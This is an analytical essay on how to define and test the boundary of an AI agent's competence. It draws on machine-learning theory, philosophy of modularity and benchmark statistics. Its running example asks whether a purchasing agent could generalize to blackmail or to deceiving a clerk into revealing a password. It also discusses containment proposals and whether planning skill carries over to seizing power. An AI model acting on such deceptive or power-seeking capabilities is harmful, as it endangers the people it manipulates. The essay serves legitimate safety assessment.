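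If R is close to 0, little of Y remains to be learned after X, as with blue and red cars. If R is close to 1, learning X hardly helped with Y, and the two are separate domains by this measure. R can be above 1 if habits acquired in learning X make Y harder to learn.

Suppose X is designing cars and Y is designing aircraft, and we measure the learning each requires by counting the worked examples a learner needs before engineers approve 80% of its designs. All the numbers here are invented.

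| Background W | Cost of aircraft, given W | Cost of aircraft, given W and cars | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and school mathematics | 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus a general engineering course | 2,500 | 2,250 | 0.90 |

With the smaller background, car design and aircraft design look closely related. A learner that has mastered car design needs 7,000 fewer examples to learn aircraft design, because it has already learned about forces, materials and testing. With the larger background, they look like separate domains. The engineering course has already taught the learner most of what the two have in common, so mastering car design saves only another 250 examples. The two rows differ only in the learner's assumed background.

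Two people can therefore disagree about whether car design is a distinct domain without disagreeing about any fact, because they take different background knowledge for granted. Enlarging the background often raises R in this way, but can also lower it. For example, knowing how air flows over a car may not help somebody design a wing until they learn the equations that apply to both.

R can also mislead when it is read without the amounts of training it compares. Suppose the manufacturer starts from a language model whose pretraining included thousands of crime novels. Training it to write effective blackmail takes 40 examples, or 38 if the manufacturer first trains it on purchasing. R is 0.95, so purchasing and blackmail are separate domains, relative to everything the model learned in pretraining. The head of security should still be worried, because 38 examples take only an afternoon's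 work and the agent is already almost able to write effective blackmail. A claim of bounded competence requires the training still needed, C(Y | X, W), to be large, whatever the value of R.

The ratio captures only part of Arbital's definition. A low R shows that learning X is a useful shortcut to Y, but not that it is the only route. In the first row of the table, a learner can still master aircraft without learning cars, given 10,000 examples. The ratio also depends on which domain is learned first. Learning aircraft first might save a lot of work on cars even if learning cars first saved little on aircraft.

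C(Y | W) is hard to measure in practice because it requires a learner that has the background but hasn't learned X. For a purchasing agent, that learner could be the language model before it was trained on purchase orders. But it would be hard to produce a version of that model that had never read about bargaining. An assessor who can't retrain the system has to rely on less direct evidence, such as measured transfer between tasks.

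### Data distribution

In machine learning, "domain" usually means a probability distribution over inputs, together with the correct answer for each input. The distribution specifies how often each kind of input occurs. Emails from glove suppliers and emails from packaging suppliers could be separate domains if they differ in length, vocabulary or tone.

Researchers use this definition to predict how well a system trained in one domain will do in another. The best-known result comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers, which are programs that put each input into a category. Suppose the manufacturer trains a classifier on glove suppliers' emails to recognise when an offer is final, and wants to know how it will do on emails from packaging suppliers. In its simplest form, the result is:

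ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- S is the source domain, where the training took place (gloves), and T is the target domain (packaging).
- h is the classifier that the manufacturer has trained.
- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the fractions of emails that h gets wrong in each domain.
- d(S, T), called the divergence, measures how different the inputs in the two domains look to learners of a given kind.
- λ is the combined error, in the two domains added together, of the single classifier that does best on both.

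The divergence depends on H, the set of classifiers the learner could produce. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other on some fraction of glove emails and some fraction of packaging emails. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. Researchers can estimate it from unlabelled emails from each domain, without knowing which ones contain final offers.

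In an invented example, the classifier gets 4% of glove emails wrong. The pair with the largest gap disagrees on 10% of glove emails and 16% of packaging emails, so d is 0.12 and half of it is 0.06. The best single classifier would get 2% wrong on gloves and 3% on packaging, so λ is 0.05. The bound is 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the manufacturer can expect the classifier to get no more than 15% of packaging emails wrong. With real data, the bound would need another term for errors in estimating d from a limited sample.

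Suppose packaging suppliers write exactly what glove suppliers write, but in capital letters. If every classifier in H ignores capitalization, the two sets of emails are identical to them and the divergence is zero. If classifiers in H can respond to capitalization, two of them may agree on every lower-case email and disagree on every email in capitals. The divergence is then 2, its maximum, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it is of no use to the manufacturer.

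The same emails can therefore be close together for one class of learners and far apart for another. Separability also depends on the learner. A learner that cannot detect colour can handle red cars once it has learned blue ones, while a learner that memorises each car individually has to learn the red ones from scratch. Arbital therefore describes separability relative to the class of algorithms doing the reasoning. Under either rule, the statement "purchasing is far from blackmail" is incomplete unless it specifies the learner.

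The λ term covers another danger, that the same words call for different answers in the two domains. Suppose "I can't go any lower" is true when a glove supplier writes it but only an opening move when a packaging supplier does. The emails could look the same in both domains but have opposite correct answers. The divergence would then be zero, but λ would be large because no single classifier could do well on both. Ben-David and colleagues' prediction is encouraging only if some classifier performs well in both domains. Checking this requires correct answers from the target domain, which the manufacturer may not have.

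Ben-David and colleagues also consider a learner that has a few labelled examples from the target domain and many from the source. They show how much weight the learner should give to each set, depending on the divergence between the domains and the number of examples. This brings their work closer to separability, because it concerns how much one domain can help in learning another.

The statistical rule suits systems that do one repetitive task on changing data. It is less helpful in deciding whether an agent's reasoning is bounded. An unusual email is improbable under a distribution but not excluded by it, so someone still has to decide how improbable an input must be to count as outside the domain. Few subjects fall outside a large language model's training data. The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so when it is high, the system may either fail or do well in the new domain.

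### Cars, vehicles or engineering

Suppose an AI designs excellent cars and lorries but poor aircraft. If its domain is cars, it also succeeds outside its domain, with lorries. If its domain is road vehicles, its competence stops at the domain's boundary. If its domain is engineering, its competence is uneven within the domain. Philosophers of psychology call the difficulty of choosing among such descriptions the grain problem.

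The problem also affects much simpler mechanisms. Beaulac asks whether vision has separate modules for detecting horizontal and vertical lines, or one kind of module for detecting edges. Sperber asks whether the mind's domains are as large as naive physics or as small as the fear of snakes.

In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, Wheeler and Atkinson find at least five meanings of "domain" in a single well-known definition, including the information a mechanism receives, the mechanism itself and the problem it solves. They choose the problem, and try to make this precise by counting only adaptive problems, meaning recurring conditions that affect how well an organism reproduces. But it is still hard to say where one problem ends and another begins. For example, a crab's hard shell protects it from predators that use pincers and from predators that crush. The shell is a general-purpose solution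 if each kind of attack is a separate problem, but a special-purpose one if being attacked is a single problem. Wheeler and Atkinson see no reason to prefer either description, and conclude that a mechanism counts as specialised or general only once people have agreed on a level of description.

*Evo Devo meets the mind* argues that the structure of an organism's development helps determine which evolutionary problems are separate problems for that organism. The same could be true of a neural network. Whether cars and aircraft are one problem or two may depend partly on how the network learned them.

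Some philosophers think these difficulties are fatal. Margolis and Laurence name Jesse Prinz among the critics who would give up the notion of domain specificity, and Beaulac cites Prinz's work for doubts that anyone can find the proper grain. In *The Contribution of Domain Specificity in the Highly Modular Mind*, Barceló Aspeitia, Eraña and Stainton (2010) make the related complaint that every mechanism is trivially specialised to answer whatever questions it answers, so people can invent domains without end. They consider eight more careful definitions, which limit either the form or the content of the information that a mechanism provides, responds to, consults or works on. Some of these only restate other ideas. A limit on the information a mechanism consults, for example, is just encapsulation. Others fit perception but not thinking, or the reverse. They apply their conclusion only to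 minds with many specialised modules for thinking as well as for perceiving, and don't propose to abandon the notion everywhere.

Margolis and Laurence reply that nobody can have meant the trivial reading, because it leaves nothing for "domain general" to describe. On their account, a general mechanism deals with many different domains, so it still differs from a specific one. They also accept very small domains. There could be a domain of handshaking, and the philosopher Richard Samuels considers a mechanism for reasoning about camels in London on Tuesdays. Such a mechanism would be domain specific, and the only objection to it is that nobody has any reason to believe it exists.

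This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't tell an assessor where to put the edge of a particular system's domain, since that depends on what the system treats as one kind of thing. Separability can sometimes help. Suppose an assessor starts from a system that has learned cars, assumes a general engineering background, and measures R as 0.05 for vans, 0.08 for lorries, 0.15 for tractors, 0.85 for helicopters and 0.90 for aircraft. The large jump between tractors and helicopters gives the assessor a reason, independent of anyone's vocabulary, to draw the line around land vehicles. If the results had risen evenly from vans to aircraft, the assessor would have to pick a cut-off and should describe it as a choice.

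### Why the boundary has to come before the results

One can always define a domain that contains exactly the tasks a system passes. The system then passes every task inside the domain and fails every task outside it. This works for any finite list of results, even results from coin tosses.

The manufacturer tried its agent on five jobs. Each job is either inside or outside a given domain, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide them. One of the 32 will match the agent's successes and failures perfectly, whatever they are. If the results were coin tosses, a single boundary that the finance director wrote down beforehand would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching, or about 3%. If he looked at the results first and could choose among twelve plausible descriptions, each dividing the jobs differently, the chance that one of them would match is 12 in 32, or about 38%.

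A longer list of tasks makes a lucky match much less likely. Twenty tasks can be divided into successes and failures in 1,048,576 ways, so twelve descriptions would have about one chance in 87,000 of including a match. But more tasks don't protect against someone who invents a new description after seeing the results. "Agreeing a price with another party" sounds like a natural category, but a clever person could find many natural-sounding phrases for a different set of successes.

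A perfect match also doesn't predict anything by itself. Suppose two domains both contain the agent's three successes and exclude its two failures, but only one of them contains negotiating a lease. Both fit all five results, yet they lead to opposite predictions about the lease. The assessor can choose between them only by using a rule that there is some independent reason to accept. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with an invented colour, "grue", which applies to things that are green and examined before a certain time, or blue and examined after it. Every green emerald anyone has examined so far is also grue. Margolis and Laurence mention grue as an example of a category that minds like ours find unnatural, but an assessor can't assume that an AI's successes will follow categories we find natural.

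The finance director's idea may still be right. He can write it down as a hypothesis and test the agent on jobs he didn't use to form it. He might ask it to negotiate a lease and an insurance premium, which fall inside his domain, and to schedule the cleaners and design a storage rack, which fall outside. The written hypothesis should include the rule he used, how he would classify borderline jobs, and the scores that would count as success and failure. If he uses separability, it should also specify the background and the learner. Otherwise he could later defend his boundary by deciding that the agent had been entitled to extra knowledge.

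### Matching the rule to the purpose

Defining a domain by subject matter is the best way to tell people what a product is supposed to do. Customers, lawyers and purchasing managers can all understand "buying industrial supplies" and can usually agree on whether a request falls within it. They should treat it only as a description of the intended work, because it doesn't predict how the product will respond to other requests.

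An engineer building a system out of parts will find it more useful to define a domain by the form of the input, because she can check that in the design. This rule gives a firm boundary for a Go program or a transcription model. She can also quickly see that she has no such boundary if one of the parts is a language model that accepts any text.

If the purchasing manager wants to know whether an agent that handled this year's emails will also handle next year's, or a new supplier's, she is asking about data distributions. Before relying on the agent, she can compare samples of the two sets of emails and collect some correct answers from the new supplier, in case it uses familiar phrases differently.

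Separability is the rule for the head of security, and for anyone else who hopes that a system skilled in one field will be harmless in another. She wants to know how much more the agent would have to learn before it could talk a clerk into revealing a password. The background should be everything the agent has already learned, including from pretraining, because anyone who misuses the agent can draw on all of it. She should ask how much learning remains as well as what the ratio is. If the agent needs 38 more examples, it makes little practical difference whether purchasing and deception are separate domains.

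## Placing planning and reasoning about other agents

Skills such as planning and predicting other people are used in many subjects, so separating purchasing from everything else doesn't settle whether they belong to the purchasing domain. If the purchasing agent can plan anything but doesn't know enough about other subjects, a good briefing may be all it needs to become competent in one of them.

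### Memory and judgement, music and mathematics

*The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) describes two ways a mind might divide up its work. On the more familiar view, it has "horizontal" faculties, such as memory, attention and judgement, which work the same way whatever the person is thinking about. On this view, a critic comparing two paintings, a lawyer telling a tort from a misdemeanour and a physicist telling weight from mass all use the same faculty of judgement. Plato's picture of memory as an aviary is also horizontal, because every piece of knowledge is a bird in the same cage.

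A vertical faculty serves only one subject. Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the founder of phrenology, thought that all mental faculties were vertical. In his view, people have separate aptitudes for music and mathematics, each with its own memory, judgement and imagination, so remembering a tune has little in common with remembering a theorem. If the purchasing agent's faculties were all vertical, we could not infer anything from its skill at planning orders about how well it could plan anything else.

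Gall's main evidence was that people are better at some things than others. He reasoned that if there were only one faculty of memory, anybody who was good at remembering music would be equally good at remembering geometry. Fodor thinks this is a mistake, because a single faculty can be strong in one use and weak in another. Top chess players, for example, remember the positions of chess pieces better than they remember other things. They do so because they understand how the pieces could have got there, not because they have a special memory for chess, and they lose the advantage when somebody arranges the pieces in a way that makes no sense.

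An assessor could repeat Gall's mistake by concluding from the agent's poor warehouse plan that it has a separate planner for warehouses. The agent may have a single way of planning that works better on orders because it understands orders better. Good scores in both subjects wouldn't show that it has only one planner, since two separate planners could both be good. Fodor points out that people can agree completely about what a mind can do and still disagree about which faculties it has, because a list of abilities doesn't identify the mechanisms behind them.

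Fodor also distinguishes a mechanism from a body of knowledge. To work out that 7 plus 12 is 19, a person needs some facts about numbers and a way of finding out what follows from them. Even someone born knowing the axioms of arithmetic might reason from them with the same mechanism she uses for law or her tax return. Similarly, training on purchase orders might give a language model new facts about purchasing without changing its planner. Fodor allows for a mind with both vertical and horizontal faculties, and a neural network could also have both.

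### The route-finder in the robotic car

The route-finder in Arbital's robotic car has a much wider domain than the car itself, because it works on any network whose links have costs. Suppose it receives this network, which has four points:

| Link | Cost |
|---|---|
| A to B | 4 |
| A to C | 2 |
| C to B | 1 |
| B to D | 5 |
| C to D | 8 |

The path from A to D through B has a total weight of 9, and the path through C has a total weight of 10. The path from A to C to B to D has a total weight of only 8, so the route-finder returns that one. If the points are junctions and the weights are minutes, it has found a quick way across town.

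Now suppose A is a stranger, D is a clerk who knows a password, and B and C are two of the clerk's colleagues. Each cost is the effort of getting from one person to the next by asking for an introduction. The route-finder does the same calculation and returns the same path, which is now a plan for reaching the clerk.

The car is still no threat to the clerk. It has cameras and street maps, but no part of it can represent an office as a network of introductions, and it would have no use for a route through that network. The car's domain is narrow because of the parts around the route-finder. An engineer who wanted to use the route-finder on offices would have to write the missing part. A language model might need only a paragraph describing who knows whom, because it can translate that description into a network itself.

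### A simple planner that accepts any belief

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives an example of a planner with no particular subject. Carruthers, in *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, imagines a very simple mechanism for means-end reasoning, which some animals might have. It works like this:

1. It takes the animal's strongest current desire, such as a desire to eat.
2. It searches memory for a belief of the form "if I do Q, I will eat", and prompts other parts of the mind to produce such a belief if they can.
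3. It checks whether Q is something the animal knows how to do and whether the circumstances allow it now. If so, the animal does it.
4. If not, it looks for a belief of the form "if R, then Q", and continues backwards in the same way.
5. After a fixed number of steps it gives up and turns to the next strongest desire.

Almost anything could be a means to something an animal wants, so this planner has to accept beliefs on any subject. But it can do very little with them. It can't even combine two beliefs with "and", so it could not discover that a door opens only if someone turns the key and pushes. Carruthers doesn't think human planning is this limited. In Margolis and Laurence's terms, his imaginary planner is specific in function but general in domain, like a rule of logic.

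Carruthers (2008), in *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, traces much confusion to two uses of the word "domain". Developmental psychologists usually mean a content domain, a class of facts or problems, such as living things. Evolutionary psychologists usually mean a task domain, the function that a mechanism performs. The two groups can therefore describe the same system in opposite ways. SOAR, a computer architecture associated with Allen Newell, can learn to make decisions about many subjects, so its builders call it non-modular. Carruthers replies that SOAR attaches a "frame" of relevant information to each goal and can consult only that frame while pursuing it, which makes it modular in the evolutionary psychologists' sense.

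In these terms, purchasing is a content domain and planning is a task domain. People who say that an AI's competence is bounded usually mean that it is limited to certain content. Evidence that the purchasing agent has a specialised mechanism for planning would not support their claim, since that mechanism might plan burglaries as readily as purchases.

### Whether any fact may bear on any question

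One way to keep an operation inside a subject would be to limit what it can consult. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) discusses Fodor's argument that no such limit can work for the systems that form our beliefs. Fodor grants that perception can be encapsulated, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. But a person deciding what to believe can't know in advance which facts will matter. He writes that "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy." For example, the carbon in old tree rings records past solar storms.

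Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny apply the argument to judgements about other people, using the detective story as an example. A detective may use a railway timetable, the time of high tide or the mud on a boot to work out that a witness is lying. Readers enjoy such stories because improbable and distant facts turn out to bear on whether somebody is telling the truth. If ordinary judgements about people work in the same way, a mechanism that could use only facts about minds would be bad at understanding them.

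According to Chandra and colleagues, Carruthers replies that most of the work in a detective story is examining physical evidence such as footprints and fingerprints, and that the detective's capacity for understanding minds can query other parts of his mind without containing the answers. Carruthers then distinguishes two kinds of encapsulation. Under narrow-scope encapsulation, a system can consult only a small, fixed part of the available information, like a clerk who may consult only the one manual on her desk. Under wide-scope encapsulation, the system can still consult only a small part, but which part can vary with the occasion, as when a clerk may request any five files from an archive of 10,000.

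Some limit is necessary because consulting everything takes too long. Carruthers uses the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation of how long it would take to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent. The obvious method, going through every combination of true and false, requires checking 2¹³⁸ combinations (about 3.5 × 10⁴¹) for only 138 beliefs. A computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in 20 billion years. Wide-scope encapsulation avoids this by keeping the amount of information consulted small, whatever it is about.

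A negotiating mechanism with narrow-scope encapsulation might be able to consult prices and delivery times but nothing about a seller's private life, which would support an assessor's claim that its competence is bounded. Wide-scope encapsulation wouldn't support that claim, because it limits only how much the mechanism can consult at once. If the purchasing agent has a search tool that returns five documents at a time, it can read very little of the company's archive in one search, but over a week it could read anything in it.

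Carruthers wants encapsulation to explain how a mind can think quickly enough to be useful, and for that purpose the amount of information a system consults matters more than its subject. If "encapsulated" instead described which subjects a system can reason about, it would be fair to object that a system free to look anything up hardly qualifies. Carruthers's focus on amount helps explain how he can regard the mind as "modular through and through", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while Fodor limits modules to low-level systems for perception and language.

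### Separating minds from parking spots

Chandra and colleagues try to build the kind of system Carruthers describes. They study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. They begin with a well-known computer model from 2017, whose input is a cartoon of a hungry graduate student looking for a food truck. The model estimates which food she prefers and where she thought the trucks were parked when she set out. Its estimates match people's judgements very well.

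Some of the model's code clearly concerns minds, such as the procedure for revising a belief after an observation. But the same code also calculates walking distances between parking spots and prevents the student from walking through brick walls, and the parts about minds are not clearly separated from the parts about parking. Chandra and colleagues therefore consider it an excellent model of how people reason about students and food trucks, but not a model of theory of mind itself.

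Someone who agreed with Fodor would have expected this. A model of pure theory of mind couldn't infer what the student wants, because that inference depends on how far she was willing to walk. If the model included distances and walls, it would no longer be only about minds.

Chandra and colleagues propose to escape the dilemma by treating theory of mind as a programming language, in which people can write many different programs. Some programming languages are designed for only one kind of job, such as SQL, which is for searching databases. A programmer can use SQL to find the ten cheapest two-bedroom flats near a station. SQL provides efficient ways to sort and filter the information about flats and stations, but the programmer has to supply that information.

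Their language for reasoning about minds is called memo, and its vocabulary includes "knows", "wants", "thinks", "chooses" and "observes". In one of their examples, Ali chooses a bar after work. He prefers good bars and dislikes walking, so the program gives each bar a value equal to its quality minus its distance, and makes his probability of choosing it proportional to e raised to that value. Suppose there are only two bars, with invented values of 1 and 0. The weights are then e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so Ali chooses the higher-valued bar with probability 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or about 73%.

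His friend Zoe wants to meet him but doesn't know where he will go. Meeting him is worth 10 to her and missing him is worth nothing, so she expects 7.3 from the better bar and 2.7 from the other one. By the same rule, she goes to the better bar about 99% of the time, and they meet about 73% of the time.

A programmer can easily get this wrong by making Zoe's choice depend on where Ali actually is. In WebPPL, a more general language for modelling chance, a program with this mistake runs without an error, and with these numbers it gives a probability above 99.9% that they meet, because it models Zoe as clairvoyant. The memo compiler, the software that turns a memo program into something a computer can run, rejects a program with the equivalent mistake. Chandra and colleagues argue that memo captures a theory of mind because of what it prevents people from writing. Python can express every model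 that memo can, but also models that make no sense as descriptions of minds.

They then rewrite the food-truck model in two parts. The first part, in ordinary Python, defines a grid of locations, the four directions the student can step in, and a function that works out where each step leads, allowing for walls. The second part, in memo, specifies that the student knows where she is, wants to reach a spot with food, and chooses the step most likely to get her there. The memo part uses the names of the Python definitions but doesn't depend on their contents, so the same few lines would work on a different campus.

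A sceptic could object that the new program still has geometry next to psychology, and its memo lines still mention locations and steps. Chandra and colleagues reply that this program is only a model of students and food trucks. The compiler, which is the same for every memo program, is what represents theory of mind.

| The compiler contains | The programmer has to supply |
|---|---|
| The idea that agents have beliefs and goals | Who the agents are and what they want |
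| A rule for choosing among actions according to their value | Which actions are possible and what each is worth |
| A rule for revising beliefs after an observation | What there is to observe |
| A ban on acting on information one doesn't have | Distances, walls and food trucks |

The compiler can also work with other specialised software. In a classic experiment with one-year-olds, a figure jumps over a hidden space, and observers infer that the space contains a wall. Chandra and colleagues reproduced adults' version of this inference by connecting memo to JAX2d, a program that simulates moving objects. The teams that developed the two programs had never been in contact. JAX2d calculated where each jump would land, and memo inferred that a sensible agent wouldn't jump unless something was in the way.

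### Who chooses the relevant facts

In the food-truck program, Chandra and colleagues decided by hand that walls were relevant and that the chemistry of bricks was not. Deciding what is relevant is a large part of what Fodor found mysterious. They therefore gave that job to a language model, DeepSeek v4, along with memo's instruction manual.

In one of their test problems, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit his friend Rachel at a University of California campus. He looks up which campus she attends and buys a plane ticket, and the problem is to judge whether he thinks she is at Irvine. The language model listed nine campuses, scored how sensible it would be to drive, take the train or fly to each, and wrote a memo program using those scores. From the ticket, the program inferred that Travis probably doesn't think Rachel is at Irvine, because flying there makes little sense, while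 flying to Berkeley does. The language model supplied the geography and the travel options, and memo inferred what Travis believed. When the problem was only whether it is quicker to drive from Boston to Dartmouth or to Yale, the language model wrote ordinary Python and didn't use memo.

This answers part of Fodor's argument. A mechanism for reasoning about minds can use facts about any subject without containing them, as long as something else selects them. But in this system a large language model selects them, and there is no obvious limit to the subjects it can draw on. The whole system is therefore much broader than its memo component. It also shows only that such a design can work, not that human minds or neural networks share it. Some researchers are looking inside networks for specialised parts of this kind.

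### Specialised for agents in every subject

The memo compiler deals only with agents, but agents appear in almost every subject. To model a glove seller, a programmer might write that the seller thinks the buyer has another offer, wants to keep the order, and chooses a price. To model a blackmail victim, she might write that the victim thinks the blackmailer will publish a photograph, wants to prevent it, and chooses whether to pay. She would have to supply different facts for each model but could use the same compiler.

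A system can therefore have a mechanism specialised for reasoning about agents and still be able to reason about agents in more than one subject. The head of security might even find the specialisation worrying. Chandra and colleagues suggest that minds have specialised systems because they save work and prevent errors, and because improving one benefits everything that uses it. If practice at haggling improved such a mechanism in the purchasing agent, the agent might get better at making threats without ever having practised them.

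To reason well about people in a new subject, a system needs the reasoning operation, the relevant facts, and a way to put those facts into a form the operation can use. A robotic car has a good route-finder but can't represent an office as a network for it to search. A purchasing agent built on a language model can usually convert facts into a usable form, and its pretraining has given it facts about most subjects. Its reasoning about agents is therefore likely to work outside purchasing, unless the operation itself depends on the subject.

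### The argument between Yudkowsky and Ngo

Alignment researchers disagree about whether very capable systems can use different reasoning operations for different subjects. In a 2021 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo argued over whether solving hard problems always involves the same deep pattern of reasoning.

Yudkowsky thinks that anything that reliably brings about a difficult result must find, among a vast number of possible actions, the few that lead to it. People do this imperfectly, but when their plans succeed, it is because something inside them resembles such a search. He prefers to start with the work that has to be done rather than the mechanism that does it, since very different mechanisms can do the same work. On this view, an AI that can plan a major engineering project already has most of what it needs to plan a seizure of power.

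Ngo thinks AI will probably become far better than people at understanding the world before it becomes far better than them at seeking power. He expects the same of some narrower jobs, such as alignment research. These jobs need less of what he calls agency, which is roughly having large-scale motives and being able to pursue them over long periods. An AI could then be very good at explaining how a company works but poor at taking one over.

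Yudkowsky offered the mathematician John von Neumann as an example, arguing that his achievements didn't come from a mind so specialised in mathematics and science that it had no opinions about politics and never considered its own goals. A reader objected that von Neumann ate far too much and drove so recklessly that he was said to wreck a car about once a year, which doesn't look like the behaviour of someone who planned everything well. The example can't settle the matter, because von Neumann's planning may have worked less well on his own life, or he may not have cared enough about his health to plan for it.

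The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Ngo affects what an assessor should expect from tests that nobody has run yet. If Yudkowsky is right, strong planning in one difficult subject is good evidence of strong planning in any other subject the system knows about. If Ngo is right, the assessor should test short and long plans separately, since a system might be excellent at short plans and poor at long ones. Experiments on whether training on games improves other kinds of reasoning are also relevant.

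### Barring an AI from modelling minds

If operations carry over between subjects, one could try to draw the boundary around an operation instead. Alignment writers have proposed an AI that could reason freely about physical things but could model minds only in limited detail. STEM AI, the plan to train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, limits the subject rather than the operation. For example, a STEM AI could work on designing a lock because that is an engineering problem, even though a good designer imagines what a burglar would try. An AI barred from modelling minds in detail could calculate how much force the bolt can withstand, but it would need someone else to work out what the burglar would try.

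The difficulty is deciding how much detail to allow, and the vocabulary of memo gives one way to be precise about it. Three-year-olds usually fail tests that require them to recognise someone else's false belief, and Chandra and colleagues model a child of this age with a version of memo that lacks the word "thinks". An AI with the same limitation could represent a clerk who wants to go home early, but not a clerk who wrongly believes that an email came from her manager. It therefore could not plan a deception by working out what the clerk would come to believe.

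The AI might still deceive the clerk in another way. Carruthers describes a low-ranking chimpanzee that knows where food is hidden and expects a dominant chimpanzee to follow her and take it. She walks the other way and starts digging. The dominant chimpanzee pushes her aside to dig there, and she runs back and eats the food. Researchers disagree about whether she means to give him a false belief or is just very good at predicting behaviour, but she gets the food either way. Similarly, an AI that had learned which emails clerks respond to could obtain a password without any idea of what clerks believe.

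The designers could forbid the AI purchasing agent to predict people's behaviour at all, but then it couldn't bargain, so the manufacturer would have no use for it. Such a ban makes more sense for an AI that designs alloys.

Removing a specialised mechanism might not be enough to stop a system from modelling other minds either. Since Python can express any model that memo can, a system that is good enough at building models in general could build a model of a mind from ordinary parts. It would have to work harder and would probably make more mistakes. Chandra and colleagues note that even experienced programmers using general languages often confuse what an agent believes with what it chooses.

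### A grid of operations and subjects

An assessor can record all this in a grid with a row for each operation and a column for each subject. The assessor must define the columns first, using whichever rule they chose for the boundary. Fodor likewise says of minds that we can't sensibly ask whether a faculty crosses from one subject to another unless we can tell subjects apart without referring to faculties.

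The manufacturer's results so far would fill the grid like this. "Good" and "poor" mean that the job requires the operation and went well or badly, and a dash means that the job hardly requires it.

| Operation | Buying supplies | Agreeing a day rate | Planning a warehouse | Getting a password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working back from an end to a first step | Good | – | Poor | Untested |
| Changing a plan when a step fails | Good | Good | Poor | Untested |
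| Predicting what somebody will choose | Good | Good | – | Untested |
| Working out what somebody wrongly believes | Good | Good | – | Untested |

Within each column, all the entries are the same except for the dashes, because the manufacturer gave each job a single score instead of scoring its separate operations. The agent may have worked back correctly from the warehouse's opening date and then drawn an aisle that was too narrow. To fill in the grid properly, the assessor needs a small test for each entry, with the same structure in every column and all the necessary facts supplied.

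For the first row, each test could have three steps that must happen in order and take two, three and nine days. In the purchasing version, these are getting a quote, getting approval and shipping the gloves. In the warehouse version, they are painting the floor, letting it dry and installing the racks. In the password version, they are three stages of a security exercise at a fictional company. The correct answer is always to start 14 days before the deadline. If an agent gets the purchasing version right and the warehouse version wrong, a missing fact about warehouse equipment can't explain the error.

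The assessor shouldn't assume that results will be the same across a row. Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, cites experiments in which people solved problems with identical structure in very different ways, depending on whether the problem involved a social contract or a danger. Brain damage can also take away the ability to reason about social contracts while leaving the ability to reason about dangers intact. So what looks like one operation may be two, at least in people.

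Once the entries are in, the assessor can decide where each operation belongs:

- If the agent performs an operation well on both sides of the proposed line, the operation belongs to the background. "Only good at purchasing" can then mean, at most, that the agent lacks knowledge or some other operation elsewhere.
- If the agent performs it well only inside the line, the operation belongs to the domain, at least until further tests show otherwise. This is the result that would best support a claim of bounded competence.
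- If nobody has tested it outside the line, the assessor should leave the question open and not count the empty entries as failures.

Good results across a row don't prove that the agent uses one mechanism throughout. Finding that out would require looking inside the network, but the head of security can make a decision without knowing. Her column is empty, and the four short tests that would fill it need only a made-up company and clerk.

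## Testing the boundary by scores and by what training carries over

The easiest way to test a proposed boundary is to compare published scores. Developers run their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If models that do well on a maths benchmark nearly always do well on a law benchmark too, both may depend on the same ability. A test that takes more work is to train a model on one subject and see how its scores on others change.

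### Scores that rise and fall together

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. Each benchmark might measure a separate ability, so that a model's score on one would not help predict its score on another. Or a single ability, the general factor, might account for everything the benchmarks have in common.

Real results fall somewhere in between, as in this invented example:

| Model | Maths | Law | Planning |
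|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 60 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is 0.85 between maths and law, 0.85 between law and planning, and 0.60 between maths and planning.

To find the general factor, a statistician rescales the three tests so that their scores are equally spread out, then finds the weighted sum of those scores that accounts for the most variation among models. In this example, that sum accounts for 85% of the variation. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n, so it would be 33% for three uncorrelated tests and 100% for three perfectly correlated ones.

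The general factor in language models is very strong. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, and they averaged 0.82. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, maths, programming and science, and one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among them, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in tests of human intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

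The factor may be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer considers the later group, which has only four models, too small to confirm a change.

None of this shows that a model uses the same mechanism for law as for maths. Suppose four companies each build a system from three separate programs, one each for maths, law and planning. The companies with more money improve all three programs, so systems that score higher in one subject tend to score higher in the others, even though the programs share nothing.

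Something similar seems to happen with real models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor in benchmark scores appears to be a stand-in for model size. It disappeared when Kearns fitted a statistical model that treats size separately from ability. Krakauer mentions other causes: early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, nearly all learn from overlapping internet text, and developers work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which treats models like people sitting an exam, accordingly describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive.

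A low correlation does not prove that the mechanisms are separate either. If every model in a sample had an equally good planner, planning would cause no differences between their scores, so the correlation would not reveal its role.

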